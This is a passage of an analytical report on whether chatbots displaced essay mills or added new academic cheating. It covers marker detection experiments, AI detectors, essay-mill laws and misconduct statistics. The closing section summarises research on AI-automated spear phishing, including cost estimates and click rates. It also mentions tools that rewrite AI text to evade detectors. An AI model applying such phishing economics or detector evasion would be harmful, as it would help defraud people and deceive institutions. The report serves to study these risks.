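Students may well care this much about penalties. In Rigby and colleagues' experiment, a student willing to pay £277 for a low-risk essay would pay nothing if it carried a one in 100 chance of repeating the year. By this formula, the student was treating the lost year as a cost of at least £27,700. (Another explanation is that people overreact to small risks.)

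Deterrence depends on how likely students think they are to get caught. Deakin University (2018), in Australia, advises its staff to tell students that markers are looking for bought work, which might deter some students even if the markers never found any. The actual risk of getting caught also grows with the number of essays a student buys or generates. If each essay has a 1% chance of being detected, a student who buys one a year for three years has a 3% chance of getting caught at least once, while a student who gets five a year from a chatbot over the same period has a 14% chance.

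### How often markers notice bought essays

Two researchers at Deakin University tested whether markers can recognise bought work when they are looking for it. In a pilot, seven markers read the same 20 psychology assignments, six of them bought. They caught the bought ones 62% of the time and wrongly suspected the others 4% of the time.

*Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating* (Dawson and Sutherland-Smith, 2018) reports a larger experiment with 15 experienced markers in psychology, nutrition, marketing and biology. The researchers bought 48 assignments from 13 websites, giving the sellers the same instructions students had received. Each marker got 20 assignments from their own course, again including six bought ones, and had to identify the bought ones. The markers caught 58% of the bought work and wrongly flagged 17% of the real work.

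The markers then attended a three-hour workshop. Those from the same course debated four assignments that had caused the most mistakes, learned whether each had been bought, and wrote a shared list of warning signs. With a new batch of 20 assignments, they caught 82% of the bought work and wrongly flagged 13% of the real work. The improvement in catching bought work was statistically significant, but the fall in false flags wasn't.

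The experiment had no group that marked both batches without the workshop, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Results also varied a lot between subjects. In marketing, the share of bought work caught rose from 33% to 100%, but only two people marked that course. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith chose not to publish their views on how to recognize bought work, partly because essay mills could use them to improve.

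In the experiment, bought work made up 30% of each batch, far more than the roughly 1% likely in practice. If trained markers did as well on 1,000 ordinary assignments, ten of them bought, they would catch eight and suspect about 129 honest students. About one in 17 of their suspicions would be correct, compared with nearly three in four in the experiment. Markers who knew that cheating was rare would presumably suspect fewer students, but they would then miss more cheating.

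### AI-written answers in real exams

In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues secretly entered 63 scripts written by GPT-4 in five psychology exams at the University of Reading, in England, alongside 1,134 scripts from real students. The AI answers outscored those of real students in the first two years of the degree (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024).

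Students took these exams at home and were allowed to use their books and the internet, but not AI. Three of the exams required four short answers within two and a half hours, and the other two required a 1,500-word essay within eight hours. The university's IT staff set up 33 fake student accounts. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a standard request and handed in its answers with few changes, deleting reference lists and altering the formatting.

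The markers didn't know about the experiment. They had the usual guidance on misconduct, which was to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, material from outside the course, and references that didn't support the claims. Nearly all of them knew that students might use ChatGPT, which was in the news every day. The marking systems had no AI detector, although some markers ran suspicious answers through one they found online.

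The markers raised concerns of any kind about only four of the 63 scripts (6%), and mentioned AI in two of those cases. All four were sets of short answers, and the markers questioned none of the 17 essays. With so few scripts, the underlying detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 15%.

The unnoticed AI scripts scored about half a degree class higher than real students' work on average, or roughly five marks out of 100. Only 16% of real students beat the median AI mark in their exam. AI's weaker result in the final-year exam is based on only three scripts.

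Scarfe and colleagues think their 6% detection rate overstates how often markers would catch real cheats, because students could edit the AI's text to make it less obvious. AI also writes better now than it did in 2023. But markers have had three more years to get used to AI writing, and people who often use AI are better at recognising it.

### Markers who were looking and markers who weren't

Markers at Deakin caught 58% of bought assignments before any training, and markers at Reading caught 6% of AI scripts. The two groups had very different jobs, so these rates don't show that using a chatbot is nearly ten times safer than buying an essay.

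| Experiment | Work the markers saw | Asked to look for cheating? | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 26 bought history essays | No | 0% |
| Medway and colleagues | 2 bought essays | No | 0% |
| Dawson and Sutherland-Smith, before training | Bought assignments in four subjects | Yes | 58% |
| Dawson and Sutherland-Smith, after training | Bought assignments in four subjects | Yes | 82% |
| Scarfe and colleagues | 63 AI-written exam scripts | Only in the usual guidance | 6% |

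Markers at Deakin only had to classify 20 assignments as bought or not, knowing that some might have been bought and that a mistake would hurt nobody. The Reading markers were grading real exams, and about one script in 20 came from the researchers. Flagging a script could start a misconduct case against someone the marker believed was a student.

It is fairer to compare the three experiments in which nobody had asked the markers to look for cheating. Those markers caught none of the bought essays and 6% of the AI scripts. If anything, this suggests that the AI scripts were slightly easier to notice, but there are too few essays to be sure, and a history essay is very different from a set of 200-word answers. To settle this, researchers would have to give the same markers bought, AI-written and honest answers to the same questions.

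People can also miss bought work when they are looking for it. On the American television programme *Good Morning America*, four former admissions officers read five application essays, and none of them picked out the one that the programme had bought. Deakin University published Dawson's response to the test. This is weak evidence, because four people guessing at random would all miss the bought essay 41% of the time. The two Deakin experiments are much better evidence, with 740 decisions between them.

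### From suspicion to proof

A university usually needs more than a marker's suspicion to punish a student, so the chance of detection in the formula is the chance that a marker notices something and reports it, and that the university then proves it. If markers noticed half of all dishonest essays and reported half of those, and the university proved a third of the reported cases, about 8% of dishonest essays would lead to a penalty.

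Dawson and Sutherland-Smith write that building a case can be almost impossible even when the marker is certain. They suggest questioning the student about the work in person, although this could disadvantage honest students who are less fluent in English.

Hiring a writer leaves more evidence than using a chatbot. There is a payment, usually a series of messages, and at least one other person who knows what happened. A university can't normally search a student's bank account or inbox, so it sees this evidence only if someone hands it over. But the seller can keep the evidence for years and may use it for blackmail. *AI providers as criminal essay mills*, a legal analysis of essay-mill laws, predicts that students will increasingly choose AI partly because it removes this risk.

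A chatbot conversation leaves a log with the AI company and perhaps in the student's account. The university normally can't see either, though it can see some traffic on its own network. The University of Glasgow, for instance, logged more than 150,000 connections to ChatGPT between May and August 2023, according to Scarfe and colleagues. But a connection doesn't show what the student asked for, and a student using mobile data wouldn't appear in the count. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may leave no log with any company.

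The comparison could be different for serious crimes. Police can often obtain records that a university can't, and they might learn more from a chatbot log than from a cash payment to an accomplice.

### Software that looks for AI writing

Plagiarism software can prove that a student copied, because it finds the source. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building such software, points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that nobody could argue with a matching sentence and a publication date. New text from a chatbot has no source to match, so an AI detector instead estimates how likely it is that AI wrote or altered a text. The first detector appeared in January 2023, according to CELT, the University of Kentucky's teaching centre.

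Early detectors of AI-written text did badly. OpenAI withdrew its detector, which had recognised only 26% of such text. Turnitin claimed that its detector caught 97% and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human-written papers, but later acknowledged that real-world results differed from its lab results.

Estimates of how often detectors mistake human writing for AI writing vary widely. Goldbach cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Luckhurst (2026), in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content*, reports that Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through Turnitin, which flagged none of the fully human ones. Turnitin had trouble with partly AI-written essays, which are probably common among real students.

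Neither figure is a good estimate for today's students in general. The 61% comes from research published in 2023 on early detectors and the kind of writer they handled worst. The later test is too small to rule out a low error rate. Even if people had written all 81 essays, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would have had about a 44% chance of flagging none of them.

A low error rate still affects many people. Washington State University ran 148,547 assignments through Turnitin's detector in one autumn term, according to *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a memo to its teachers. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would have raised almost 1,500 false alarms.

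A university can also trust a detector's flags more when AI writing is common. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 200 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it correctly flags 160, so 95% of its flags are right, but it also flags eight students who wrote their own work. If only ten are AI-written, it correctly flags eight and wrongly flags about ten. Suspicion of AI use is therefore more likely to be right than suspicion of buying an essay, because more students use AI.

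False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the risk that cheating adds. In the first example, the easily recognised chatbot carried a 5% chance of a $20,000 penalty, an expected penalty of $1,000. If honest work carries a 1% chance of the same penalty, using the chatbot adds only four percentage points to the risk, or $800 to the expected penalty. The detector does not deter a student whose own writing triggers it as often as a chatbot's does.

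These errors have already affected hearings. At Washington State, 33% of hearing-board cases about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector's result as evidence. Some of those students may have cheated, but the university couldn't show it. Steptoe, a law firm, warns that recent court cases show the danger of relying too heavily on detectors or preventing students from challenging the results. Fortune (2025) reports that some teachers now hesitate to raise suspected violations for fear of accusing a student unfairly.

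Students can also use software that rewrites AI text so that detectors are less likely to flag it. Davis describes a "cat and mouse game" in which these tools are improving and detectors have mixed success against them. The tools mostly help people who set out to cheat, so a detector may catch careless students more often than determined ones.

### Universities give up on detectors

Several universities outside Britain had dropped AI detection by early 2026. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, lists UCLA and UC San Diego in 2024, Waterloo in Canada in September 2025, and Curtin in Australia in January 2026. Washington State cancelled its detector in February 2026. Davis wrote that six other American research universities, including Berkeley and Michigan State, had already banned the software in misconduct cases.

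HEPI wrote in July that British universities hadn't followed. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* that by October, Newcastle and Westminster had joined Southampton in deciding to leave Turnitin altogether. False accusations were only part of the reason. Newcastle and Southampton objected to terms that might let the company use students' work for AI purposes, though Turnitin says it doesn't train a generative model on that work. Westminster wanted a simpler system for handing in coursework. It also considered the plagiarism checker largely useless against AI writing and the AI detector too prone to false alarms.

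Moorhouse and Jia (2026), in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, write that many institutions still treat detector scores as evidence and that some have set a score above which they may discipline a student. But Lagonsin (2026), in *Turnitin sees shift from AI detection to classroom use*, reports that even Turnitin's own research found institutions were moving away from relying on detection alone.

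England's university regulator now favours preventing AI use over trying to prove it afterwards. The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026), based on conversations with more than 300 students and staff, concludes that detectors don't reliably identify AI use and that universities usually can't establish whether a student followed the rules. It recommends "secure" assessment, which will often mean tests without AI, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to 'protect sector's reputation'* (2026).

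Dropping an AI detector raises marginal uplift, while moving to supervised exams lowers it. If a university drops its detector but still sets take-home essays, cheating with a chatbot becomes less risky, while the risk of hiring a writer stays about the same. Supervised exams make it much harder to use either. If AI pushes a university into replacing most of its essays with exams, students may buy less work than they did before chatbots, and total cheating could fall below its old level. A fair estimate of the chatbot's effect would then have to include the cost of running the exams and any learning lost from writing fewer essays.

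### Laws against essay mills

Governments have tried to stop cheating by targeting people who sell assignments. In England, the Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022 makes it an offence to complete all or part of an assignment commercially for a student at an English institution, or to advertise such a service. Sellers face a fine, and students commit no offence. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the seller meant to help anyone cheat. A seller can escape liability by showing that it couldn't have known, even with reasonable care, how the student would use the work. A notice saying that essays are "for reference only" isn't enough to show this.

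*AI providers as criminal essay mills* found that prosecutors had taken no action under the law as of 2024. Britain's advertising watchdog had challenged some misleading advertisements, but its rulings usually lead to a reworded advert rather than a fine. The law may still have deterred some sellers, and it lets universities tell students that these businesses are illegal.

Australia's 2020 law is tougher. It covers sellers abroad and allows up to two years in prison and fines of up to 100,000 Australian dollars for a commercial service. Groves and Nagy point out that even unpaid help from a friend can lead to a civil fine, although the minister responsible said the government didn't intend to pursue friends and family.

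Australia's higher education regulator also has money set aside for enforcement and can get websites blocked. After it agreed a procedure with the country's main internet providers, it no longer needed a court order for each site. By 2022 it was monitoring about 600 sites and had blocked 40, which had attracted about half a million visits a month.

This is clearly more than England has achieved, but not every visit leads to a purchase, and a blocked mill can reopen at a new address. Blocking mainly makes sellers harder to find, but the students Rundle and colleagues surveyed said that not knowing where to find a writer was one of their weaker reasons for not buying. Groves and Nagy also object that the law doesn't address why students want to cheat, so it may push them towards methods it doesn't cover.

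*AI providers as criminal essay mills* argues that the English and Australian laws against essay mills could apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because neither requires proof that the provider intended to help students cheat. Offering the chatbot for free might not exempt it from the English law, since free access is part of how these companies make money. The case would be much weaker in New Zealand, where the law requires an intention to give a student an unfair advantage.

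An English prosecution would still face serious obstacles. A student who pastes in last year's exam question to practise sends the same request as one who means to hand in the result, so an AI company could argue that it could not tell them apart even with reasonable care. The offence must also take place in England or Wales, and most large AI companies are in the United States. Australia's law can apply to them there, but blocking a general chatbot would also cut off the businesses that depend on it, which few governments would want.

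Apps that market themselves as essay writers are easier targets for enforcement. The legal analysis found one on social media in 2023 that promised an AI-written essay within 24 hours and said it was registered in Britain. Such an app would probably break the English law. But a student who lost access to it could ask an ordinary chatbot for the same essay.

A ban that covers essay mills but not chatbots also changes the baseline. At the invented university, 150 of the 1,200 chatbot users would otherwise have bought work. Suppose a ban had already led half of those 150 to do their own assignments before the chatbot arrived. The chatbot's uplift would then be 825 students, not 750, because it would include the 75 who went back to cheating by using the chatbot.

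## Whether chatbots replaced paid writers or added new cheating

For the invented university, we assumed what each chatbot user would have done without a chatbot. Real universities can only count the students they catch, and the counts from two Australian universities support opposite conclusions.

### Two Australian universities

Contract cheating cases at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney fell by 43% in 2024, from 232 to 132, according to *UNSW's rising academic misconduct* by Noise at UNSW. Meanwhile, UNSW (2025) reports that AI cases rose from 166 to 530. Even if the drop of 100 contract cheating cases came entirely from students switching to chatbots, they would account for only about a quarter of the 364 additional AI cases.

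But most of the rise in AI cases may come from a change in what the university counted. UNSW's *Student Conduct and Complaints Annual Report 2023* (2024) explains that the 166 cases were serious ones that schools within the university had referred to a central office. Nobody recorded the cases that schools dealt with themselves. The 2024 figure includes both kinds, and schools handled two-thirds of the proven cases as low-level plagiarism. If that share applies to all 530 cases, about 177 were serious, only slightly more than the 166 in 2023.

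Less serious plagiarism cases at UNSW fell from 853 in 2022 to 546 in 2023, and the university suggested growing AI use might explain the drop. In 2024 they rose 113%, to about 1,160. Subtracting the AI cases that schools handled leaves about 810, close to the 2022 level. UNSW thinks better detection and recording probably explain most of the 2024 increase, so the earlier fall is weak evidence that students had switched from copying to AI.

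The fall in contract cheating could be more meaningful, but detected cases had already been declining since a peak in 2021, when assessment was online. They are also a small part of all contract cheating. If 1% to 3% of UNSW's roughly 69,000 students bought work in 2023, as the Australian surveys suggest, there were about 700 to 2,100 buyers. Staff found 100 fewer of them the next year, possibly just because they had less time to look.

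Some students may also have moved between recorded categories of misconduct without changing what they did. UNSW's investigators found paid services that had relied heavily on AI without telling the customer. If a marker recognises the AI text and nobody discovers the payment, the university will record AI misuse, so a student who still buys essays will appear to have switched to a chatbot.

Contract cheating cases at Deakin University rose from 514 in 2022 to 969 in 2023 and 1,179 in 2024. The university's *Student Academic Integrity 2024 Annual Report* attributes the increase in detection to technology that searches for contract cheating on a large scale. Deakin also pursues past cheating by students who are about to graduate, so some cases it found in 2024 may be several years old.

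AI was involved in 427 of the 1,179 cases, which leaves 752 without it. The total for the year before was 969, which probably also included some AI cases, but Deakin doesn't say how many. If there were more than 217, contract cheating without AI rose. If there were fewer, it fell, which could suggest that students were hiring fewer people.

### Whether using a chatbot is contract cheating

Deakin's total depends on a disputed definition of contract cheating. UNSW defines it as engaging another person to do the work, while Deakin also includes some misuse of AI.

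The case for counting AI use as contract cheating is that the student still hands over the work and gets the same unearned mark. A university may also be unable to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote an essay. The case against is that using a chatbot involves no deal, no accomplice and usually no payment, so a university would need different methods to prevent it. Measuring substitution also requires separate categories, because a student who switches from an essay mill to a chatbot doesn't change the combined total.

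British universities also classify AI misuse differently. University of East Anglia's *FOI_25-037 Cases of academic misconduct* (2025) includes it in contract cheating, which had fewer than five cases in each of four years and then 69 in 2023–24. University of Aberdeen's *Academic Discipline Update (2024/25)* (2026) treats it as a kind of plagiarism. Someone comparing only the contract cheating figures would conclude that East Anglia had a sudden rise in cases and Aberdeen had almost none.

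The table separates the AI cases and then combines them with the rest.

| University and period | Contract cheating without AI | AI cases | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW, 2023 | 232 | 166 | 398 |
| UNSW, 2024 | 132 | 530 | 662 |
| Aberdeen, 2023–24 | 1 | 21 | 22 |
| Aberdeen, 2024–25 | 2 | 69 | 71 |
| Deakin, 2024 | 752 | 427 | 1,179 |

With AI cases included, contract cheating at UNSW rose by 66% instead of falling by 43%. That count is too broad, though, because UNSW's AI cases include students who used translation and paraphrasing tools, and running your own essay through one of those is not much like hiring a writer. Deakin is more selective about which AI cases it counts as contract cheating, and recorded another 260 under other headings, nearly all as falsification or fabrication.

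### AI and plagiarism cases in Britain

For The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025), journalists asked 155 British universities how many cases of misconduct they had proved, and 131 supplied some data. The table gives the proven cases per 1,000 students. (The article doesn't clearly date the first plagiarism figure, but it seems to be from 2019–20.)

| Academic year | AI misuse | Plagiarism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
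| 2019–20 | Not available | 19 | Not available |
| 2022–23 | 1.6 | Not available | Not available |
| 2023–24 | 5.1 | 15.2 | 20.3 |
| 2024–25 (projected) | 7.5 | 8.5 | 16.0 |

Plagiarism fell as AI misuse rose, which looks like substitution. We would expect this, since students who used to copy can avoid plagiarism software by switching to a chatbot. The combined total even fell in the last year, which makes it look as if chatbots added no cheating.

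But these are only the cases that universities proved, and copying is much easier to prove than AI use. Suppose universities prove half of all plagiarism and 5% of AI misuse. Then there would have been about 30 actual cases of plagiarism and 102 of AI misuse per 1,000 students in 2023–24, or 132 in total. Under the projected figures, there would be 17 and 150, or 167 in total. Actual cheating would have risen by 26% while proven cases fell by 21%.

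Between the last two rows, proven plagiarism falls by 6.7 cases and proven AI misuse rises by 2.4. Assuming the chance of proving each kind of cheating stayed the same in both years, total cheating rose if universities were less than 36% as likely to prove a case of AI misuse as a case of plagiarism (2.4 divided by 6.7). That seems quite likely, since markers at Reading questioned only 6% of the AI scripts, and proving misuse takes much more than questioning a script.

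However, the chance of proving misconduct probably changed. The student union's advocacy service at the University of Melbourne, UMSU, saw misconduct cases increase significantly as more staff began to use Turnitin's AI detector in 2023 and early 2024. If British universities also got better at catching AI misuse, part of the rise in proven cases came from that. Plagiarism counts could soon fall even if students copy as much as ever. Times Higher Education's *More universities end Turnitin contracts as concerns mount* (2026) covers universities that are giving up the plagiarism checker, and those that don't replace it may catch less copying.

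Changes in record-keeping could produce the same pattern. More than 27% of the universities that responded to The Guardian didn't record AI misuse separately in 2023–24. If one of them filed AI cases under plagiarism and then created a separate category for them, its plagiarism count would fall and its AI count would rise even if students behaved the same. The set of universities also varied from year to year, because some had records for only part of the period.

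Individual universities don't all follow the national pattern. East Anglia's plagiarism cases rose from 196 to 239 in the year its AI cases appeared. Aberdeen's fell from 356 in 2021–22 to 54 in 2024–25, but the decline began before the university had recorded any AI cases, and the 69 AI cases it recorded in 2024–25 are far too few to account for the drop. At Deakin, plagiarism cases halved between 2023 and 2024, partly because the university had started sending students with poor academic practice to an educational programme instead of recording a breach.

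Even if the British figures do reflect substitution, chatbots mostly replaced copying. Plagiarism counts reveal very little about how many students stopped paying writers.

### Lost business at essay mills

Essay mills don't publish their orders, so researchers have used visits to their websites as a rough substitute. Two studies of Spanish sites, both covering 2019 to 2024, seem to conflict. *Contract Cheating Websites in Spain* (2025) reports a significant increase in visits from unpaid search results across 63 sites, particularly between 2021 and 2023. Comas Forgas, Vallespir Adillón and colleagues, in *Contract Cheating Websites In Spain (2019–2024)*, found a surge in visits across 44 sites during the pandemic, followed by a decline from 2023.

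Both findings could be true if traffic climbed until some point in 2023 and then fell, with the first study covering only the climb and the second covering the fall as well. The different samples may also explain some of the disagreement, since a few large sites can dominate a total.

The timing of the decline fits the arrival of chatbots, and England's ban on essay mills can't easily explain a fall in Spain. But remote assessment had probably increased demand during the pandemic, and universities were now returning to normal. Search engines had also begun answering questions directly, which can reduce visits to all kinds of websites.

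Visits can also fall faster than orders. Comas Forgas and colleagues found that visitors who came through advertisements were fewer but more engaged. If the visitors who disappeared were mostly browsing, the mills may have kept many of their customers.

Essay mills elsewhere also seem to have lost visitors without disappearing. In *Have LLMs destroyed essay mills?*, Carrigan cites data from Joseph Thibault showing that traffic to the mills fell significantly and traffic to AI writing services aimed at students jumped. Carrigan wonders whether some students still choose mills because they are anxious about what counts as cheating with AI. The University of Sydney warns on its *Academic integrity* page that contract cheating companies still aggressively target its students.

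Chegg, an American company whose subscribers can get answers to homework questions, has published much more precise figures. UNSW has caught students posting exam questions there during online exams. Chegg's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $51.85 million, 50.7% lower than a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue fell 40% year on year to $46.5 million, and that weaker site traffic cut into subscriptions.

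Chatbots give students an obvious reason to cancel Chegg, but many subscribers used it to study, and the company's accounts don't separate them from those who used it to cheat. If a student used to pay for an explanation of a calculus problem and now gets one from a chatbot, Chegg loses a subscriber and the amount of cheating stays the same.

The people who wrote the essays have lost income too. An extract on downes.ca from the news site Rest of World describes Collins, a 27-year-old Kenyan who wrote for American students. Collins made $900 to $1,200 a month in 2022 but later made $500 to $800, and blamed AI tools such as ChatGPT. The drop is about 38%, using the midpoint of each range.

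Later accounts of the Kenyan trade are hard to reconcile. The Guardian's *Inside the world of Kenya’s ‘shadow scholars’ paid to write essays* (2025) describes a secret industry that makes billions of dollars a year. The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022*, which summarises reporting by Satariano and Mozur, describes an industry in Nairobi that has shrunk to almost nothing. The accounts may differ partly because the first covers a worldwide business and the second covers a single city. Even in Nairobi, one writer who drafts with AI and rewrites by hand said business was as good as ever.

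Falling earnings can make it look as if chatbots replaced more purchases than they did. Collins might have written just as many essays for 38% less each. Or if one writer with a chatbot now produces the 20 essays a week that five writers used to produce, four writers have lost their jobs but students are buying the same number of essays.

Still, the website visits, Chegg's results and the writers' accounts all suggest that chatbots took a lot of business from paid help. The share of today's AI cheating that replaced paid help depends on how many students use AI without permission.

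### Separating forbidden AI use from permitted use

The most quoted student surveys don't show whether chatbots replaced paid writers or added new cheating. HEPI found in early 2025 that 88% of students used AI for assessments, and 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, reports that the figure had reached 94% by March 2026. These figures include students who asked a chatbot to explain a theory or suggest a structure, which their universities may well have allowed.

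*To cheat or not to cheat?* (Dai, Nie and colleagues, 2026) measured dishonest use separately. The researchers advertised an online questionnaire on social media to undergraduates at several Chinese universities. Only 40 of the 1,200 who responded didn't use AI. The researchers excluded those 40 and another 115 who had given the same answer to every item. Of the 1,045 students left, 50.1% scored at least 5 on a 7-point scale of academic dishonesty with AI.

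Nearly everyone in the sample used AI, but only about half scored high for dishonesty. The score doesn't count assignments, so this doesn't mean that half of students regularly hand in AI-written essays. The sample was also limited to people who saw the link and wanted the ¥5 payment. Still, the gap shows how badly a figure for all AI use could overstate misuse.

Surveys can also miss misuse that students don't recognise as misuse. Dai and colleagues cite a survey at eight Hong Kong universities that asked whether writing the prompts takes enough effort to justify students submitting the chatbot's text as their own work. A fifth of students with lower grades strongly agreed that it does. Such students could truthfully answer that they had never cheated with AI, even if their university would expel them for submitting that text.

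A rough upper limit on replaced purchases is still possible. Chirikov and colleagues put knowing misuse at about 10% of US undergraduates who use AI, and about 2% of students in ordinary Australian surveys admitted to ever having bought work. If 2% of American students also used to buy work and all of them switched to AI, they would make up about a fifth of those knowing misusers.

People probably hide buying work more than they hide using AI. If 5% had really bought work, the working figure for Australia, and the 10% figure for AI use is accurate, former buyers could make up as much as half of the AI users. That would require every former buyer to have switched to AI, including those who had bought a single essay years earlier.

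The share is smaller if we count assignments. Suppose, as at the invented university, that buyers used to purchase two assignments a year and that each student who cheats with AI now gets five a year from a chatbot. Then 8% of the AI assignments would replace purchased ones if 2% of students had been buyers, and 20% would if 5% had been. These estimates are generous because they assume that everyone who had ever bought work bought it every year.

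Most AI cheating therefore seems unlikely to have replaced paid writing, because students never bought that many essays. This holds even if chatbots put nearly every essay mill out of business.

### Surveys before and after ChatGPT

The rest of the AI cheating might still have replaced copying, help from friends or other free methods. The best way to find out is to ask students the same questions about all kinds of cheating before and after chatbots arrived.

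Lee, Pope, Miles and Zárate (2024), in *Cheating in the age of generative AI*, used anonymous surveys from the same three American high schools to compare how much students reported cheating before and after ChatGPT became available in November 2022. Overall, the rates stayed fairly stable, although the changes differed by type of cheating. Most students thought having a chatbot write a whole paper should be against the rules, but many supported using one to get started or to explain new ideas.

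Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots*, which surveyed 4,354 students at six high schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. They concluded that the spread of AI hadn't changed patterns of cheating.

If students cheat with AI and the total amount of cheating doesn't rise, they must be cheating less in other ways. A student who used to copy a friend's homework might now ask a chatbot. On this evidence, a large share of AI cheating could be replacing other cheating, even though very few of these students would ever have paid a writer.

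Both studies call for caution, mainly because they took place early. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) reports that 13% of American teenagers used ChatGPT for school in 2023, compared with 54% who used chatbots for schoolwork by February 2026. Even if many of the 13% had started cheating because of ChatGPT, the overall rate at three schools might barely have moved. Chatbots also wrote much worse essays in 2023 than they do now.

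The surveys might also miss an increase in how often students cheat. If 60 out of 100 students go from copying homework once a month to using a chatbot every week, the share who cheat stays at 60%, but the number of dishonest assignments roughly quadruples. Schools also differ from universities, where students do more of their assessed writing at home and may get caught less often.

Small reports that nearly 60% of the 1,458 teenagers in the Pew Research Center's 2026 survey said students at their school used chatbots to cheat "very often" or "somewhat often". This doesn't show that cheating has risen since the earlier surveys. The teenagers were describing their classmates, and one well-known cheat could lead everyone in a class to give the same answer. A similar question about copying homework, asked in 2019, might also have produced a high figure.

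Most likely, chatbots replaced a large part of the paid trade, but the purchases they replaced account for a minority of AI cheating, and probably a small one. Chatbots probably replaced more copying than paid writing, because copying was more common and switching is so easy. The amount of entirely new cheating is much less certain. American high schools showed little sign of an overall increase in the first year and a half, but that may no longer hold now that far more students use much better chatbots. At universities, the proven cases are consistent with anything from a fall in total cheating to a considerable rise.

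### How to measure the displaced share

A better study would test what people who cheat with chatbots would do without them. Researchers could adapt Rigby and colleagues' essay-buying experiment so that students could also copy from a website, ask a friend or use a chatbot. Anyone who chose to cheat with the chatbot would then choose again without it.

Suppose 100 students choose to have a chatbot write their assignment. Without it, five would buy an essay, 30 would copy or get a friend to help, and 65 would write their own. The chatbot then replaced other cheating for 35% of the students, but only 5% would have paid someone. Researchers would have to ask about several assignments, since a student might buy one essay but write the next without help. Students might also exaggerate how honest they would be, though rewarding truthful answers could partly correct this.

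Chatbot outages would provide evidence about how students behave when they lose access. If a popular chatbot stopped working for a day in deadline week, researchers could check whether essay mills received more orders than on similar days, though they would need a mill or a payment company to cooperate. The increase would underestimate how many students would pay a writer if there were no chatbots, because students could use a different chatbot during the outage and a writer might not be able to finish in time.

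Universities could also re-examine old work to measure how much paid cheating has really declined. Deakin already searches for contract cheating at scale, and UNSW's investigators often work backwards from one suspicious assignment. Of 199 students' cases that began with a single assignment or subject, 78 turned out to involve more. A university that applied the same method to every year of its records from 2019 to 2026 could compare those years without mistaking better detection for more cheating.

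The university would still need an estimate of AI cheating that doesn't depend on whom markers suspect. It could choose assignments at random and question the students about them in person, although a student can learn an AI-written essay well enough to discuss it. Suppose recorded purchases fell from 100 to 40 in every 10,000 assignments, and the university estimated from the interviews that AI wrote 1,000 in every 10,000 against the rules. At most 60 of those 1,000, or 6%, replaced a purchase. To find out how many of the other 940 were new cheating, the university would have to measure copying and unpaid help in the same way.

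## Fraud, propaganda, sexual images and cyberattacks

Most AI cheating probably didn't replace paid writing, but the share of AI use that replaces paid human work could be different for fraud, propaganda, fake sexual images and cyberattacks. People could get human help with all of these before AI, but the price and the skill involved varied a great deal.

### Phishing emails

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. It was common long before chatbots and still is. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025.

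Most of this work took little skill. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study of 113 million emails from 92 organisations. The study found that most attackers who had taken over an employee's account sent generic text to colleagues. Many of these attacks still succeeded.

A message researched for one person is more convincing but takes longer to write. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) researched and wrote such messages by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person. That much labour costs about $19 at average American pay, or $3 at average Russian pay. An AI system did the same work for about four cents.

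They also tested the emails on 101 people recruited around universities, who expected marketing emails. Each person was randomly assigned to get one of four kinds of phishing email. The click rate was 12% for a generic email, 54% for one written by human experts, 54% for one that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% when a person checked the AI's work. But each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for AI emails could be more than 25 percentage points above or below the rate for the experts' emails.

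AI phishing emails did worse than human ones in an experiment a year earlier. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30% to 44% of people clicked on emails by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using expert rules. AI seems to have caught up quickly, although part of the gap closed because the human emails did worse in the later experiment.

Bethany and colleagues ran a much larger test on about 9,000 employees of an American university. AI-written emails were about as effective as those written by communications professionals, and more effective when the message referred to current events at the university.

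These results suggest that AI adds little to what a fraudster can do if they already employ a good writer. A fraudster who writes badly and can't afford to hire a good writer gains much more. For both, the largest change may be in the price of good writing.

### How much cheaper phishing becomes

Heiding and colleagues estimated how a phisher's hourly earnings would compare with the pay from an ordinary job. They assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. They took the 2.35% from legitimate marketing because they found no credible figure for fraud. On these assumptions, an American who used human-written emails would earn $31 an hour less than in an ordinary job, while one who used AI would earn $66 an hour more.

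This comparison makes human writers look too expensive. Heiding and colleagues counted 30 minutes of work for each recipient of the expert email, but in the experiment everyone in that group got the same email. If we spread the 30 minutes over 24 recipients, the human phisher ends up about $48 an hour better off instead of $31 worse off.

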